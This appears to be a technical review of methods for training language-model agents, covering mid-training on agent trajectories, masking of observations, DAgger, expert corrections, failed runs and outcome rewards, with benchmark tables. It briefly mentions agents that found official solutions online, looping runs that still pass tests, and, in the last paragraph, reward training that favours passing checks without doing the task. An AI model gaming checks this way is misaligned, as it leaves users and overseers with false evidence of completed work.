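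Their first method collects factual statements from web pages and old search results and files each one under a name, such as "Paris". The statements about Paris include the number of visitors to the Louvre in 2024, an outbreak of bedbugs in 2023, and aircraft orders from the 2025 air show. A language model combines these into a puzzle that identifies the city only indirectly. The solver must find which buyer at the city's air show placed as many firm orders as options. The answer is Riyadh Air, with 25 of each.

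A model then writes an analysis of the question, a plan and the first tool call, such as a search query. The example stops there because the next step would depend on what the tool returned. Su and colleagues can't check whether the plan works, but they know which facts are needed, so they use another model to judge whether following the plan is likely to uncover them. This filter removed 43.5% of the examples and raised the share of good ones from 50% to 82%.

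In other examples, a model guesses the answer from memory, then sees the relevant facts and corrects its reasoning. The corrected reasoning reads as if the writer had worked everything out step by step. If the example leaves out those facts, it has the flaw that Ortega and colleagues described, where a record omits what the expert knew. A model trained on it could learn to assert facts instead of searching for them.

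The second method expands real trajectories, including ones that developers had discarded during earlier post-training. At every step, a model writes other actions the agent could have taken. The training text lists these and the real action in random order. It then states which option the agent chose and continues with the real observation. The text ends by stating whether the agent's final answer was right. With four alternatives per step, a ten-step trajectory would contain 50 possible actions instead of 10. Su and colleagues want the model to learn to make decisions instead of memorising one path. Nobody ran the alternatives, so the text can't show whether any was better than the agent's choice.

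They tested both methods on 50 billion tokens, followed by the same SFT. BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find online.

| Training before SFT | BrowseComp, English | BrowseComp, Chinese | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 29.8% | 67.0% |
| Questions, plans and first actions | 31.4% | 37.0% | 72.8% |
| The same, mixed with choices at each step | 31.4% | 40.1% | 69.9% |

The first method accounts for most of the improvement. Mixing in the choices helped on the Chinese questions and made no difference on the English ones. The drop on GAIA is three questions out of 103.

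The benefit doesn't depend on one SFT recipe. With three different SFT sets, the fully trained AgentFounder base model beat the ordinary Qwen model on all four tests that Su and colleagues report, by about 6 points on average. The study lacks a control that trains the Qwen model on the same number of tokens of the original web pages. AgentFounder's extra training data contained many facts as well as plans, so some of the gain may come from the facts.

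### Software work, rebuilt and recorded

*daVinci-Dev* builds two kinds of training data from public pull requests. The first kind rearranges each pull request into the order in which an agent would work. Each document opens with the project and the issue, then lists the relevant files, prints their full contents, and ends with the edits. The last three parts correspond to locating the fault, reading the code and changing it. In the Python documents, a language model adds a summary before the edits and rewrites uninformative commit messages. The edits in these documents are search-and-replace commands, which many agents use. The first kind of data totals 68.6 billion tokens.

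Training on these documents gives the model practice at reading code and then editing it, but it doesn't restore the search that a pull request omits. The files listed as relevant are the ones the merged patch changed, and the model that wrote the summary had already seen the patch. A model that imitates these documents learns to name the right files before looking for them.

The second kind of data doesn't have this problem. The team built working copies of projects with their tests, and ran an agent based on the open model GLM-4.6 up to four times on each task. They kept about 74,000 runs, totaling 3.1 billion tokens, and the tests passed in a quarter of those runs. Beyond its general knowledge, GLM-4.6 got all its information about a project from observations in the record, so a model trained to imitate the runs has nearly all the information that GLM-4.6's choices depended on.

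The table shows success rates on SWE-bench Verified for models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The small SFT set has 0.11 billion tokens, mostly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The large one has 0.7 billion tokens, all from the successful GLM-4.6 runs.

| Mid-training data | SFT data | 32B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Small set | 34.8% | 38.0% |
| All pull requests | Small set | 39.5% | 46.4% |
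| None | Large set | 53.0% | 56.6% |
| Python pull requests only | Large set | 52.9% | 56.5% |
| All pull requests | Large set | 54.1% | 58.2% |
| All pull requests and real runs | Large set | 56.1% | 58.5% |
| Real runs only | None | 43.7% | 47.1% |
| Python pull requests and real runs | None | 49.9% | 54.8% |

Mid-training on rearranged pull requests helped a lot when the model had few real runs to learn from. It added 8.4 points to the larger (72B) model's score with the small SFT set, but only 1.6 with the large set, where the Python pull requests alone added nothing. The team concludes that the scale and diversity of the pull requests matter most, but this is hard to reconcile with the table. Without any mid-training, replacing the small SFT set with the large one raised the same model's score by 18.6 points.

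The last two rows give the best evidence that the pull requests help. A model trained only on real runs solved 47.1% of the tasks, and adding Python pull requests raised this to 54.8%, without any SFT. The runs apparently teach a model how to work in the harness, and the pull requests give it more examples of how code changes.

The benefit of adding real runs to mid-training before SFT is less clear, at 2.0 points for the smaller model and 0.3 for the larger one. Some of this small gain may come from repetition, because the successful runs appeared three times in mid-training and then five times in SFT.

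### NVIDIA's controlled test

Singhal and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison with Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a 30-billion-parameter model. Their test of natural data compared a copy of the model without mid-training to a second copy with it. A third copy trained on the full mixture, about a tenth of which was agent records, for the same 100 billion tokens and went through the same SFT.

The agent records number over a million and contain about 30 million tool calls. They come from more than ten harnesses and cover software, command-line work, web search and general tool use. In an early version of the collection, a third of the records had more than 20 model turns and 17% had only one. NVIDIA saves its best records for SFT, so the mid-training mixture contains the rest, including records from older teacher models. Filters remove unfinished runs, malformed tool calls, and runs in which the agent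 found the official solution in the project's history or online.

| Test, after SFT | No mid-training | Natural data only | Natural data and agent records |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 59.7% | 60.5% | 63.5% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 55.9% | 57.1% | 59.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 22.9% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the agent records account for 3.0 of the 3.8 points. The second and third copies were trained on the same number of tokens, so extra training can't explain the difference between them. This comparison is better evidence than AgentFounder or daVinci-Dev provides.

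The third copy saw more trajectories, but their variety or earlier place in training may matter more than their number. The SFT stage already contained 100 billion tokens of agent work. When Singhal and colleagues stopped SFT at 33 billion tokens, the copy without mid-training scored 57.1%, so the other 67 billion tokens added only 2.6 points. About 10 billion tokens of lower-quality records in mid-training added slightly more than that. NVIDIA didn't test a longer SFT stage, so this explanation remains a guess.

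Each comparison also rests on a single training run. Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be chance, especially on Terminal-Bench, which has only 89 tasks. The 3.0-point difference on SWE-bench Verified is only slightly larger. All three tests favour the full mixture, though, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

A longer version of the experiment started from a copy of the model that had already trained on long documents. After 500 billion tokens of the full mixture and the same SFT, its score rose from 60.7% to 64.5% on SWE-bench Verified, from 55.8% to 62.8% on the multilingual version, and from 32.0% to 35.5% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Most of the gains on Verified and Pro came within the first 100 billion tokens, but the multilingual score was still rising at 500 billion.

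The published results don't show whether the model became more reliable or just more able. On SWE-bench Verified, the chance of at least one success in three attempts rose from 72.2% to 75.0%, so mid-training let the model solve some tasks it hadn't solved before. NVIDIA doesn't report pass^3, the chance that all three attempts succeed, but we can calculate its limits. The average success rate before mid-training was 60.7%. If the model solved no task exactly once, pass^3 was 3 × 60.7 − 2 × 72.2, or about 38%. If it solved no task exactly twice, pass^3 was (3 × 60.7 − 72.2)/2, or about 55%. After mid-training, the same limits are about 44% and 59%. The ranges overlap, so pass^3 could have risen a lot or even fallen.

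There is some evidence that the model wasted fewer tokens after mid-training. An attempt at SWE-bench Pro counts as a failure if it fills the entire 256,000-token context, which happened in 4.1% of attempts without mid-training and 0.6% after 500 billion tokens of it. This 3.5-point drop is as large as the model's whole gain on the benchmark, though many of those attempts would presumably have failed anyway.

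### A different harness

The agent records made the biggest difference when Singhal and colleagues changed the harness. The SWE-bench results so far come from OpenHands, an open-source harness, but the researchers also tested the three copies from the 100-billion-token experiment in five other harnesses.

| Harness | No mid-training | Natural data only | Natural data and agent records |
|---|---|---|---|
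| OpenHands | 59.7% | 60.5% | 63.5% |
| OpenCode | 52.0% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Claude Code | 46.0% | 50.7% | 60.9% |
| Pi | 45.7% | 48.8% | 59.9% |
| Hermes | 43.3% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Codex | 42.1% | 45.9% | 61.1% |
| Average | 48.1% | 49.9% | 59.8% |

The full mixture raised the average by 11.6 points, three times the gain on OpenHands alone. The tasks were the same in every harness, so the copy without mid-training must have had abilities it couldn't use when its tools and instructions changed.

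Rabanser and colleagues' measure of robustness can be applied to a switch from OpenHands to one of the other five harnesses. The average score is then 0.77 without mid-training, 0.79 after mid-training on natural data and 0.93 after mid-training on agent records. This is the clearest sign in any of these studies that training on agent records improves an aspect of reliability, and not only the average success rate.

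However, the model had already trained on records from some of these harnesses. In the early version of the collection, 19% of the trajectories came from Codex, where the gain was largest. Familiarity doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the model also gained 14.9 points in Claude Code, which supplied only 1.3% of the trajectories. Pi and Hermes aren't named in the list, although some trajectories have only a generic or unknown label. The model gained 14.2 points in Pi and 6.7 in Hermes, so some of the skill seems to carry over to harnesses it hasn't seen. Singhal and colleagues note that they never trained on records from just one harness, so they can't tell whether variety was necessary.

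### Weaker results on the larger model

Mid-training helped the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Super less consistently. After 280 billion tokens of mid-training and full SFT, its scores changed as follows.

| Test | No mid-training | After mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 11.7% | 15.7% |
| BrowseComp (subset) | 61.8% | 64.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.9% | 74.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 69.0% | 67.9% |
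| SWE-bench Pro | 53.9% | 51.8% |

Repeated tests of Super typically differ by about 2 points on DeepSWE and 1 point on SWE-bench Verified and Pro. The gain on DeepSWE's long tasks is therefore probably real, but the gain on SWE-bench Verified may not be. Singhal and colleagues don't read the two declines as a consistent effect, because those scores were level or slightly better after the shorter SFT stage. That reading is reasonable, but it also means the mixture didn't reliably improve ordinary bug fixing in a model that was already good at it.

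The results across harnesses are again more impressive. After 65 billion tokens of mid-training and a short round of supervised fine-tuning, Super's score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only 0.6 points in OpenHands but by an average of 8.6 points in the other five harnesses. NVIDIA didn't train a version of Super without the agent records, so we can't tell how much of these gains came from those records.

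### Should a model learn to predict observations?

All of NVIDIA's results so far come from models trained with the observations masked. The researchers also mid-trained Lightning on 100 billion tokens with and without the mask, then applied identical SFT to both versions. The masked version solved 37.8% of SWE-bench Verified and the unmasked version 27.5%. The gap was about as wide with three attempts. Singhal and colleagues suggest that tool responses are often long and noisy, so learning to predict them takes capacity away from learning to act.

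Other developers include observations on purpose. Meta's Code World Model, an open model from 2025 with 32 billion parameters, learned in mid-training to predict how a program's variables change as it runs and what a computer returns when an agent runs a command. The idea is that a model will choose better actions if it can predict their results. The daVinci-Dev team also masked nothing in mid-training, and they say the real runs taught their model how its environment behaves.

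These choices conflict, but the results may not. daVinci-Dev didn't train a masked version for comparison. Its 72B model reached 54.8% without any SFT, so learning to predict observations doesn't stop a model from becoming a decent agent. The model might still have done better with observations masked.

The amount of agent data probably isn't the explanation, since real runs made up about 6% of daVinci-Dev's full mixture, counting repeats, and agent records made up about 10% of NVIDIA's. The SFT that followed may matter more. NVIDIA ran this test with an earlier SFT recipe, and even the masked version scored far below the 63.5% reached with the later recipe. In daVinci-Dev, better SFT cut the mid-training advantage from 8.4 points to 1.6, and it might also shrink NVIDIA's 10-point gap.

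The content of the observations could also matter. When an agent opens a file, the observation is the whole file, and predicting it mostly means guessing code that the agent's action didn't determine. The value of a variable after a line of code runs is short and follows from what the model has already read. A test result is somewhere in between. NVIDIA's result concerns the tool responses in agent records. The researchers do include build logs and system logs in their mixture as text to predict, so they haven't rejected learning about environments altogether.

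Finally, the benefit may appear only after reinforcement learning, as the small differences did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Meta used a great deal of reinforcement learning on its model, whereas NVIDIA compared its two versions after SFT alone.

For a developer with a pipeline like NVIDIA's, masking is the safer choice because it did much better in the only direct test at this stage. To explain the difference, researchers could mask file contents but not test results, and compare the models before and after reinforcement learning.

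### Smaller models and other tools

Agent records also help much smaller models. The *Youtu-LLM* team at Tencent ended the pretraining of their 2-billion-parameter model with a stage of 340 billion tokens, about 60% of which were agent trajectories. The team built some of these trajectories backwards from finished research papers. They treated each paper's citations as the sources a good researcher would find, then generated searches that led to those sources through a real search engine.

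During this stage, the model's average score on an extended version of APTBench rose by more than 6 points. The increase was roughly logarithmic, with each doubling of the data adding about the same amount, and much of it came in the first 34 billion tokens. AgentFounder improved in a similar pattern. Its average pass@3 on several research benchmarks rose from 54.2% to 62.2% over 315 billion tokens, and 3.8 of those 8 points came in the first 15 billion.

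APTBench favors Youtu-LLM because the model's training data included practice at the same component skills, such as finding a fault and producing a patch. The scores after post-training are more informative. The model solved 17.7% of SWE-bench Verified with the agentic stage and 12.4% without it. With eight attempts per task, it solved 33.4% and 26.2%. Scores also rose by between 1.5 and 2.8 points on four other agent benchmarks and fell by 1.3 points on BFCL, a test of calling functions correctly. But the version without the stage was trained on 340 billion fewer tokens, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the trajectories from the effect of more training.

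Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) included the missing control in *MidTool*, a study of general tool use, such as looking up an order or calling a weather service, in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. About half of their 20.3-billion-token training mixture is filtered web pages, manuals and code. Most of the rest is exercises that a language model wrote about those documents, such as choosing the right tool or filling in its arguments. Complete tool-use trajectories make up 9%.

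The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model after identical SFT. τ²-Bench is a newer version of τ-bench, and MCP-Universe tests agents on real online services. The general mixture is a 20-billion-token sample of the Allen Institute's mid-training data.

| Mid-training data | BFCL | τ²-Bench | MCP-Universe (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 8.5% | 13.2 |
| General mixture | 43.1% | 7.4% | 5.4 |
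| Filtered documents | 42.3% | 7.3% | 12.2 |
| Documents and trajectories | 47.6% | 4.2% | 6.8 |
| Documents and exercises | 44.7% | 9.0% | 8.5 |
| Everything | 50.3% | 12.2% | 18.7 |

The full mixture did much better than the same amount of general data, so extra training alone doesn't explain its advantage. Adding only the trajectories to the documents made the model better at calling functions but worse at everything else, including the customer-service conversations of τ²-Bench. It apparently learned the form of a tool call without learning when to make one. The exercises, in which the model practises reading a tool's description and finding the right details, seem to have taught it that. Similarly, in daVinci-Dev, real runs worked much better when combined with pull requests.

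Jiang and colleagues also tested whether these skills transfer to new environments. They trained some models with reinforcement learning in 526 synthetic environments, and the mid-training mixture contained runs from environments of the same kind. On MCP-Universe, which uses real services, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 25.2 with both mid-training and reinforcement learning, compared with 15.7 with reinforcement learning alone. The share of tasks it fully completed rose from 5.0% to 9.5%, so the skills did transfer, although performance started from a very low level.

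Training on records of general tool use has a clear limit. No version of either model completed any of the web-search tasks in MCP-Universe, while AgentFounder, whose training data was mostly about search, improved a great deal on similar questions. General practice with tools evidently doesn't teach a small model to keep looking for evidence over many steps, which is close to what people mean by pursuing a goal.

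### Where the agency comes from

Nearly all of these records depend on a stronger model. GLM-4.6 produced daVinci-Dev's real runs, three versions of GPT-5 wrote many of MidTool's trajectories, and GLM-5.2 generated most of NVIDIA's SFT data. When researchers removed the agent records and kept only natural text, most of the benefit disappeared.

Training on agent records is therefore mainly a way of passing on agency that another model already has. That model may itself have been trained on other models' records, since GLM-4.5's mid-training also included synthetic agent trajectories. But this doesn't explain how the first capable agent acquired its agency. Ordinary text seems an unlikely source. Reinforcement learning on checked results is a better candidate, because it lets a model discover behaviour that nobody has demonstrated.

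Copying is still useful because it takes much less compute than discovery and can raise a weak model to the point where it sometimes succeeds, which gives an outcome reward successes to reinforce. It also has a limitation that more records of the same kind won't remove, which is that they show the situations that the teacher's actions led to. GLM-4.6's runs include its own errors and its attempts to recover from them, but they aren't on-policy data for a weaker student, which will make other errors.

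## Can models learn reliability from mistakes?

Suppose a student model, trained on a stronger agent's successful runs, is fixing the discount bug from the earlier example. It edits the tax function by mistake, and now two tests fail instead of one. The stronger agent would rarely have made this edit, so the training data probably contain no example of noticing and undoing it.

Small models can become more likely to repeat a tool call after seeing it fail. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, showed a failed call to six instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Among a fixed set of candidate calls, the probability of choosing that call rose from 6% before the failure to 54% after it. Replacing the call's exact text with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect, so much of it seems to be copying, as in the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues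 found. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports that agents doing household tasks in ALFWorld succeeded more often after researchers deleted failed turns from the agents' records. Deletion makes sense when a failed command changed nothing, but an agent that has edited the tax function has to know about the edit to undo it.

### DAgger

The classic way to fill this gap is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, adapt it to language models. Each round has four steps:

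1. Run the learner on some tasks. The expert takes each turn with probability β and the learner takes it otherwise. β falls towards zero from round to round.
2. In every state the run reaches, ask the expert what it would do there, whoever actually acts.
3. Add each state and the expert's answer to the dataset, which also keeps the answers from earlier rounds.
4. Retrain the learner to give the expert's answers, and start again.

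In the example, the expert might respond to the wrong edit by reverting it. The learner then trains on that response, with its own bad edit included as context but not as a target.

In theory, DAgger makes the imitator's loss grow in proportion to the task's length rather than its square. This depends on mistakes being reversible, unlike the dead ends in Rajaraman and colleagues' proof. Software agents can usually undo their mistakes, for example by reverting an edit, but some actions, such as sending an email, are irreversible.

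Li and colleagues trained student models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the expert. The table shows their success rates on 466 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| SFT on the expert's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, expert finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
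| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

In on-policy distillation, the student does the whole run alone, and training then moves its token probabilities towards the expert's. A weak student soon makes mistakes it can't recover from, so much of the expert's feedback is on runs that are bound to fail. DAgger avoids this because the expert takes many of the turns in the early rounds.

Li and colleagues also measured how far the 4B student's predictions were from the expert's during the student's own runs. With SFT, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. We would expect this if SFT makes a student better at copying the expert in situations the expert encounters, but not in those the student encounters on its own runs.

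SFT raised the share of the 4B student's runs that ended with a submitted patch from 52% to 98%. DAgger did not raise that share further, and its advantage came from better patches.

### Letting an expert take over

In December 2025, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues introduced a simpler method in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*. The student starts a task and hands the run to the expert at a random turn between 0 and 30. The expert continues to the end without being told that another model made the earlier moves. Training keeps only the runs whose final code passes the tests, and it masks the student's turns, so the student sees its own mistakes but learns only the expert's response to them. In one run, the student failed to find a bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found it, wrote a patch and tested it.

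Unlike DAgger, this method produces complete runs, so the tests can check whether the expert's advice worked. But it loses DAgger's theoretical guarantee, because all the states after the switch result from the expert's actions.

The larger student was a 32-billion-parameter coding model already trained on 2,000 runs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also the expert. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified.

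| Further training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 expert runs and 961 corrected runs | 39.0% |
| 2,000 expert runs and 961 corrected runs | 40.0% |
| The same, without masking the student's turns | 31.8% |
| The same, masked but without a filter for repetition | 36.4% |

The even mixture beat a similar number of pure expert runs by 4.6 points, a relative improvement of 13%. A 7-billion-parameter student model improved by 14% in relative terms. Corrected runs therefore seem to help more than extra demonstrations, although the best results came from using both.

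The size of the advantage is uncertain. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark and harness, with a student from the same model family, and found that two evaluations of one model could differ by as much as 4.8 points. Lauffer and colleagues also measured a score of 36.4% for an earlier model trained on about 5,000 expert runs, compared with its published score of 40.2%.

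Masking the student's own turns made a much larger difference for the 32B student. When it also trained on those turns, nearly all of the benefit disappeared, even though every run had ended in success. Training it on complete successful runs of its own made it worse. It apparently benefited from the situations it got itself into, but not from imitating its own actions in them. The 7B student did about as well with or without the mask.

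Douglas and colleagues' theorem might suggest that a model should gain from imitating its own wins, but it counts any win as equally good.

Passing the tests was too weak a filter for software agents' training runs. Some tasks were so easy that an agent could repeatedly read the same files in small chunks and still finish with working code. A model trained to imitate such a run learns to loop, and because a loop contains many nearly identical actions, a single run can have a large effect. Lauffer and colleagues removed runs in which the agent took exactly the same action three times in a row or used at least 20 file-reading commands in a row.

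Only 3.6% of the 32B student's runs failed this check, yet leaving them in lowered its score by 3.6 points. The 7B student failed it in 8.5% of runs. On SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the benchmark, the 7B student scored 17% with the filter and 11% without it, below its starting score of 13.3%. An outcome reward would miss the same problem, since a looping run that passes the tests receives the full reward.

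### Corrections in pretraining text

People who make a mistake while writing usually delete it, so ordinary text rarely shows an error followed at once by its correction. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested the effect of training on text that does. They trained models from scratch on computer-generated maths problems in which many quantities depend on one another. The usual mistake is to start calculating a quantity before finding the values it depends on. In the altered text, a solution contained the name of such a quantity, then a marker meaning "go back", then a step that was possible.

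All the pretrained models in the comparison trained on the same number of tokens, so those whose data included corrections trained on fewer problems. The hardest problems in the first column of results needed 23 operations, while the training problems of that type needed at most 15.

| Training | Hardest problems of one type | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free text | 78.3% | 91.8% |
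| Text with errors inserted at a rate of 20% | 88.3% | 96.2% |
| Text with errors inserted at a rate of 50% | 94.5% | 97.5% |
| Error-free text, then light fine-tuning on corrections | 78.3% | 92.9% |
| Error-free text, then full fine-tuning on as many tokens again | 88.6% | 96.9% |

The models didn't learn to make the errors. With an error rate of 20%, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Suppose half of the steps in the text are wrong, but at a given point there are two possible right steps and eight possible wrong ones. Each right step then has a probability of about 25% and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that picks the most probable step picks a right one. This is also why masking the errors made almost no difference. A real agent's errors are less random. If it always makes the same mistake at the same point, that mistake can become the most probable step,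 which may be why masking made such a difference in Lauffer and colleagues' experiments.

Detecting a mistake doesn't necessarily enable a model to correct it. Models trained on error-free text already had internal states from which a small classifier could detect a wrong step with 99% accuracy. But when Ye and colleagues used this classifier to make a model back up and try again, the model's accuracy on a set of hard problems rose only from 78% to 80%. Training on corrections raised it to about 95%.

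The last two rows of the table show the effect of introducing corrections after pretraining. Light fine-tuning (LoRA), which adjusts a small set of extra weights, gave little or no benefit at this error rate, and with fewer adjustable weights it made the model worse. Full fine-tuning worked, but it used as much text as the original training. Ye and colleagues conclude that corrections belong in pretraining, but a large mid-training stage that updates all the weights might work just as well.

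In the s1 project, a little fine-tuning was enough to bring out self-correcting reasoning, which seems to conflict with Ye and colleagues' result. But s1's starting model had been trained on a large part of the internet, perhaps including many worked corrections, whereas Ye and colleagues' starting models had been trained on none. Both results would make sense if a little fine-tuning can bring out self-correction but can't create it.

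Real corrections are hard to collect, so Ye and colleagues also tried fake ones. They took a random later step of a correct solution, inserted it too early and marked it as a mistake. At a rate of 10%, this raised the average to 95.5%, nearly as high as with real errors. At a rate of 50%, the average fell to 74.6%, far below the result of error-free training. Some of the fake errors were valid steps in a different order, so training on many of them may have taught the models to abandon good work.

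The evidence for larger models is less direct. *daVinci-Dev* kept failed agent runs in its mid-training data because they show an agent debugging with real error messages. It didn't train a version without them, so its results don't show whether the failed runs helped.

### Failed runs

Developers usually discard failed runs, which make up most of the data for hard tasks. In the public collection that Slinko and colleagues used, 61% of about 25,000 runs had failed. They took 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge every step. It marked 7.1% of the steps in failed runs as harmful, compared with 4.1% in successful runs. The researchers then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on different combinations of this data and tested each model seven times on SWE-bench Verified.

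| Training runs | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| Successes | 30.9% |
| Failures | 28.5% |
| Failures, with harmful steps masked | 29.7% |
| Successes and failures | 28.5% |
| Successes and failures, with harmful steps masked in the failures | 32.2% |
| Successes and failures, with harmful steps masked in both | 29.4% |

Training on failed runs alone gave the model 90% of the improvement that training on successful runs did. Most of what it learned from a run, such as how to search a project and use the tools, evidently didn't depend on whether the run succeeded. But adding unlabelled failures to the successes lowered the score by 2.4 points, so the model was also learning some of the errors. When the harmful steps were excluded from the training loss but kept in the context, adding the failures raised the score by 1.3 points instead.

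That gain is small, and two models trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average. The comparison between masked and unmasked failures is better supported, because Slinko and colleagues repeated the training several times and still found a gain of 1.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 1.8.

In the main result, the model solved 45.8% of tasks at least once in seven attempts, whether it was trained on successes alone or on the best mixture. Its average success rate on the tasks it could solve was 67% with successes alone and 70% with the mixture. If this isn't chance, the masked failures made the model more consistent without making it more capable.

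Identifying harmful steps more accurately might help more. In 20 hand-labelled runs, Claude found only 28% of the harmful steps. *FailForge* (2026) explains that finding them is hard in large software projects because the tests check only the final result, and an early mistake may cause damage much later. Masking the apparently harmful steps in successful runs made the results worse, perhaps because some of those steps were not mistakes.

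In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a case where unlabelled failures did help. They fine-tuned models on written solutions to maths problems, using either solutions with the right final answer or solutions with the wrong one. A 7-billion-parameter model scored about 53.5% on maths after either kind of training. On general reasoning, which it hadn't trained on, it scored 66.2% after the wrong solutions and 51.4% after the right ones. They suggest that wrong solutions contain many valid steps and are more varied, so the model is less likely to overfit to a few templates.

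This doesn't contradict Slinko and colleagues. They trained and tested on similar tasks, and Tian and colleagues also found little or no benefit in that setting. Another reason for caution is that many of the maths solutions marked wrong may have been correct. An automated reviewer put 71% of them in an error category called "evaluation system", which may mean that the marking was at fault, and only 5% in "logical". When Tian and colleagues trained models on general-knowledge questions instead, where logical errors were the largest category, training on wrong answers had a much smaller advantage outside the training domain.

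Other methods tell the model which examples are failures. Tian and colleagues describe earlier work that adds a marker or prefix to correct and incorrect examples during training. The model can then learn from both, and the user asks for the correct kind. Like asking a Decision Transformer for a win, this can make a model avoid good openings that the agents in its data usually wasted. A label at the end of a run can't steer the actions before it, but it can teach the model to predict whether they will work, as it did in the padlock experiment.

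Another option is to change the goal. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite the instruction so that a failed run becomes a success at something else. For instance, if an agent was looking for a kettle under $30 but ended up at a $45 one, its run correctly shows how to find the $45 kettle. Human raters accepted 97.1% of the new labels on a web-browsing benchmark, and relabelling 3,000 runs cost about $3. But the relabelled run no longer contains a mistake, so it may teach a model to use a shop's website but not to notice that the price is too high.

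Finally, training can raise the probability of good actions and lower that of bad ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, treating an expert's actions as good and the model's own alternatives as bad. In a simulated online shop, success rose from 47.3% with imitation alone to 53.1%, but training collapsed within tens of steps, and the 53.1% comes from the best version before the collapse. They got better results by showing the model what its alternatives led to.

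### Trying other actions without a reward

In the early experience method, the model starts from a state in an expert's demonstration, proposes several actions of its own, and carries them out. The results serve as feedback without anyone scoring them. For example, if the model enters an invalid date while booking a flight, the feedback is the error message.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues used these results in two ways. The first trains the model to predict what happens next, by minimising

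L = −Σ log p(s′ | s, a; θ)

where s is the state, a is the action the model tried, and s′ is the state that followed. Ordinary imitation of the expert comes afterwards. In the other method, the model sees the results of the expert's action and its own, and writes an explanation of why the expert's was better. If the expert clicked on a $15 blue shirt and the model tried a $30 red one, the explanation might point out that the budget was $20. The model then trains to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action.

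The table shows success rates for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Environment | Imitation | Predicting results | Explaining the better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| TravelPlanner | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| τ-bench | 35.9% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| WebShop (online shop) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

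Both methods beat imitation in all eight environments and with all three models tested. On WebShop, an eighth of the demonstrations was enough to beat imitation of the full set. The advantage also held on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, where predicting results raised the success rate from 63.3% to 78.1%.

A control experiment shows how much seeing the results of alternative actions matters. When the model wrote explanations of the expert's actions without seeing those results, its success rate on WebShop fell to 25.0%, far below plain imitation. Those explanations could include invented facts, much like the delusions Ortega and colleagues described.

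The success of the prediction method is also relevant to the dispute about masking observations, because the method trains a model on the kind of text that NVIDIA masked. NVIDIA trained on other agents' observations and actions together, whereas the prediction method trains on observations that result from the model's own actions and leaves imitation to a separate, later stage. Either difference could explain why predicting observations helped in one case and hurt in the other.

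Early experience needs no reward, but it needs an expert and assumes the expert's action is the best one. Explanations worked best with two to four alternatives per state, partly because larger sets sometimes included actions that would also have succeeded. The model also takes only one step away from the expert's path. It learns what its mistake leads to and what it should have done instead, but it never practises the next move from the resulting state, as it would with DAgger.

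## What does rewarding successful outcomes add?

Training with an outcome reward doesn't require an expert, because the model learns from its own attempts. A model that edits the wrong function has to continue from there, so it practises the later moves that the early experience method leaves out. Developers don't need to know how to do a task, as long as they can check the result. But the model has to succeed sometimes to earn any reward.

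### How the update works

GRPO, the algorithm in most of the studies below, reinforces the attempts that beat their group's average. If attempt i earns a reward rᵢ of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and r̄ is the average reward in its group of G attempts, then the attempt's weight is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

The standard version also divides this by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the model's tokens more likely in attempts with a positive weight and less likely in attempts with a negative weight.

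Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at the discount bug and four pass the test. The average is 0.25, so each success counts for 0.75 and each failure for −0.25. If 12 had passed, each success would count for only 0.25, so a success counts for more when successes are rarer.

Training also limits how far one batch of attempts can move the model. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The quantity to maximise for that token is

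min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

With ε at 0.2, a token from a successful attempt earns nothing more once it has become 20% more probable.

Every token in an attempt gets the same A, so a pointless detour gets as much credit as the decisive edit in the same run. Training on many attempts partly corrects this, because pointless detours should be about as common in failures as in successes. A detour would still earn credit if only successful runs had time for it. And if the model can pass the check without completing the task, training will reward it for doing so.

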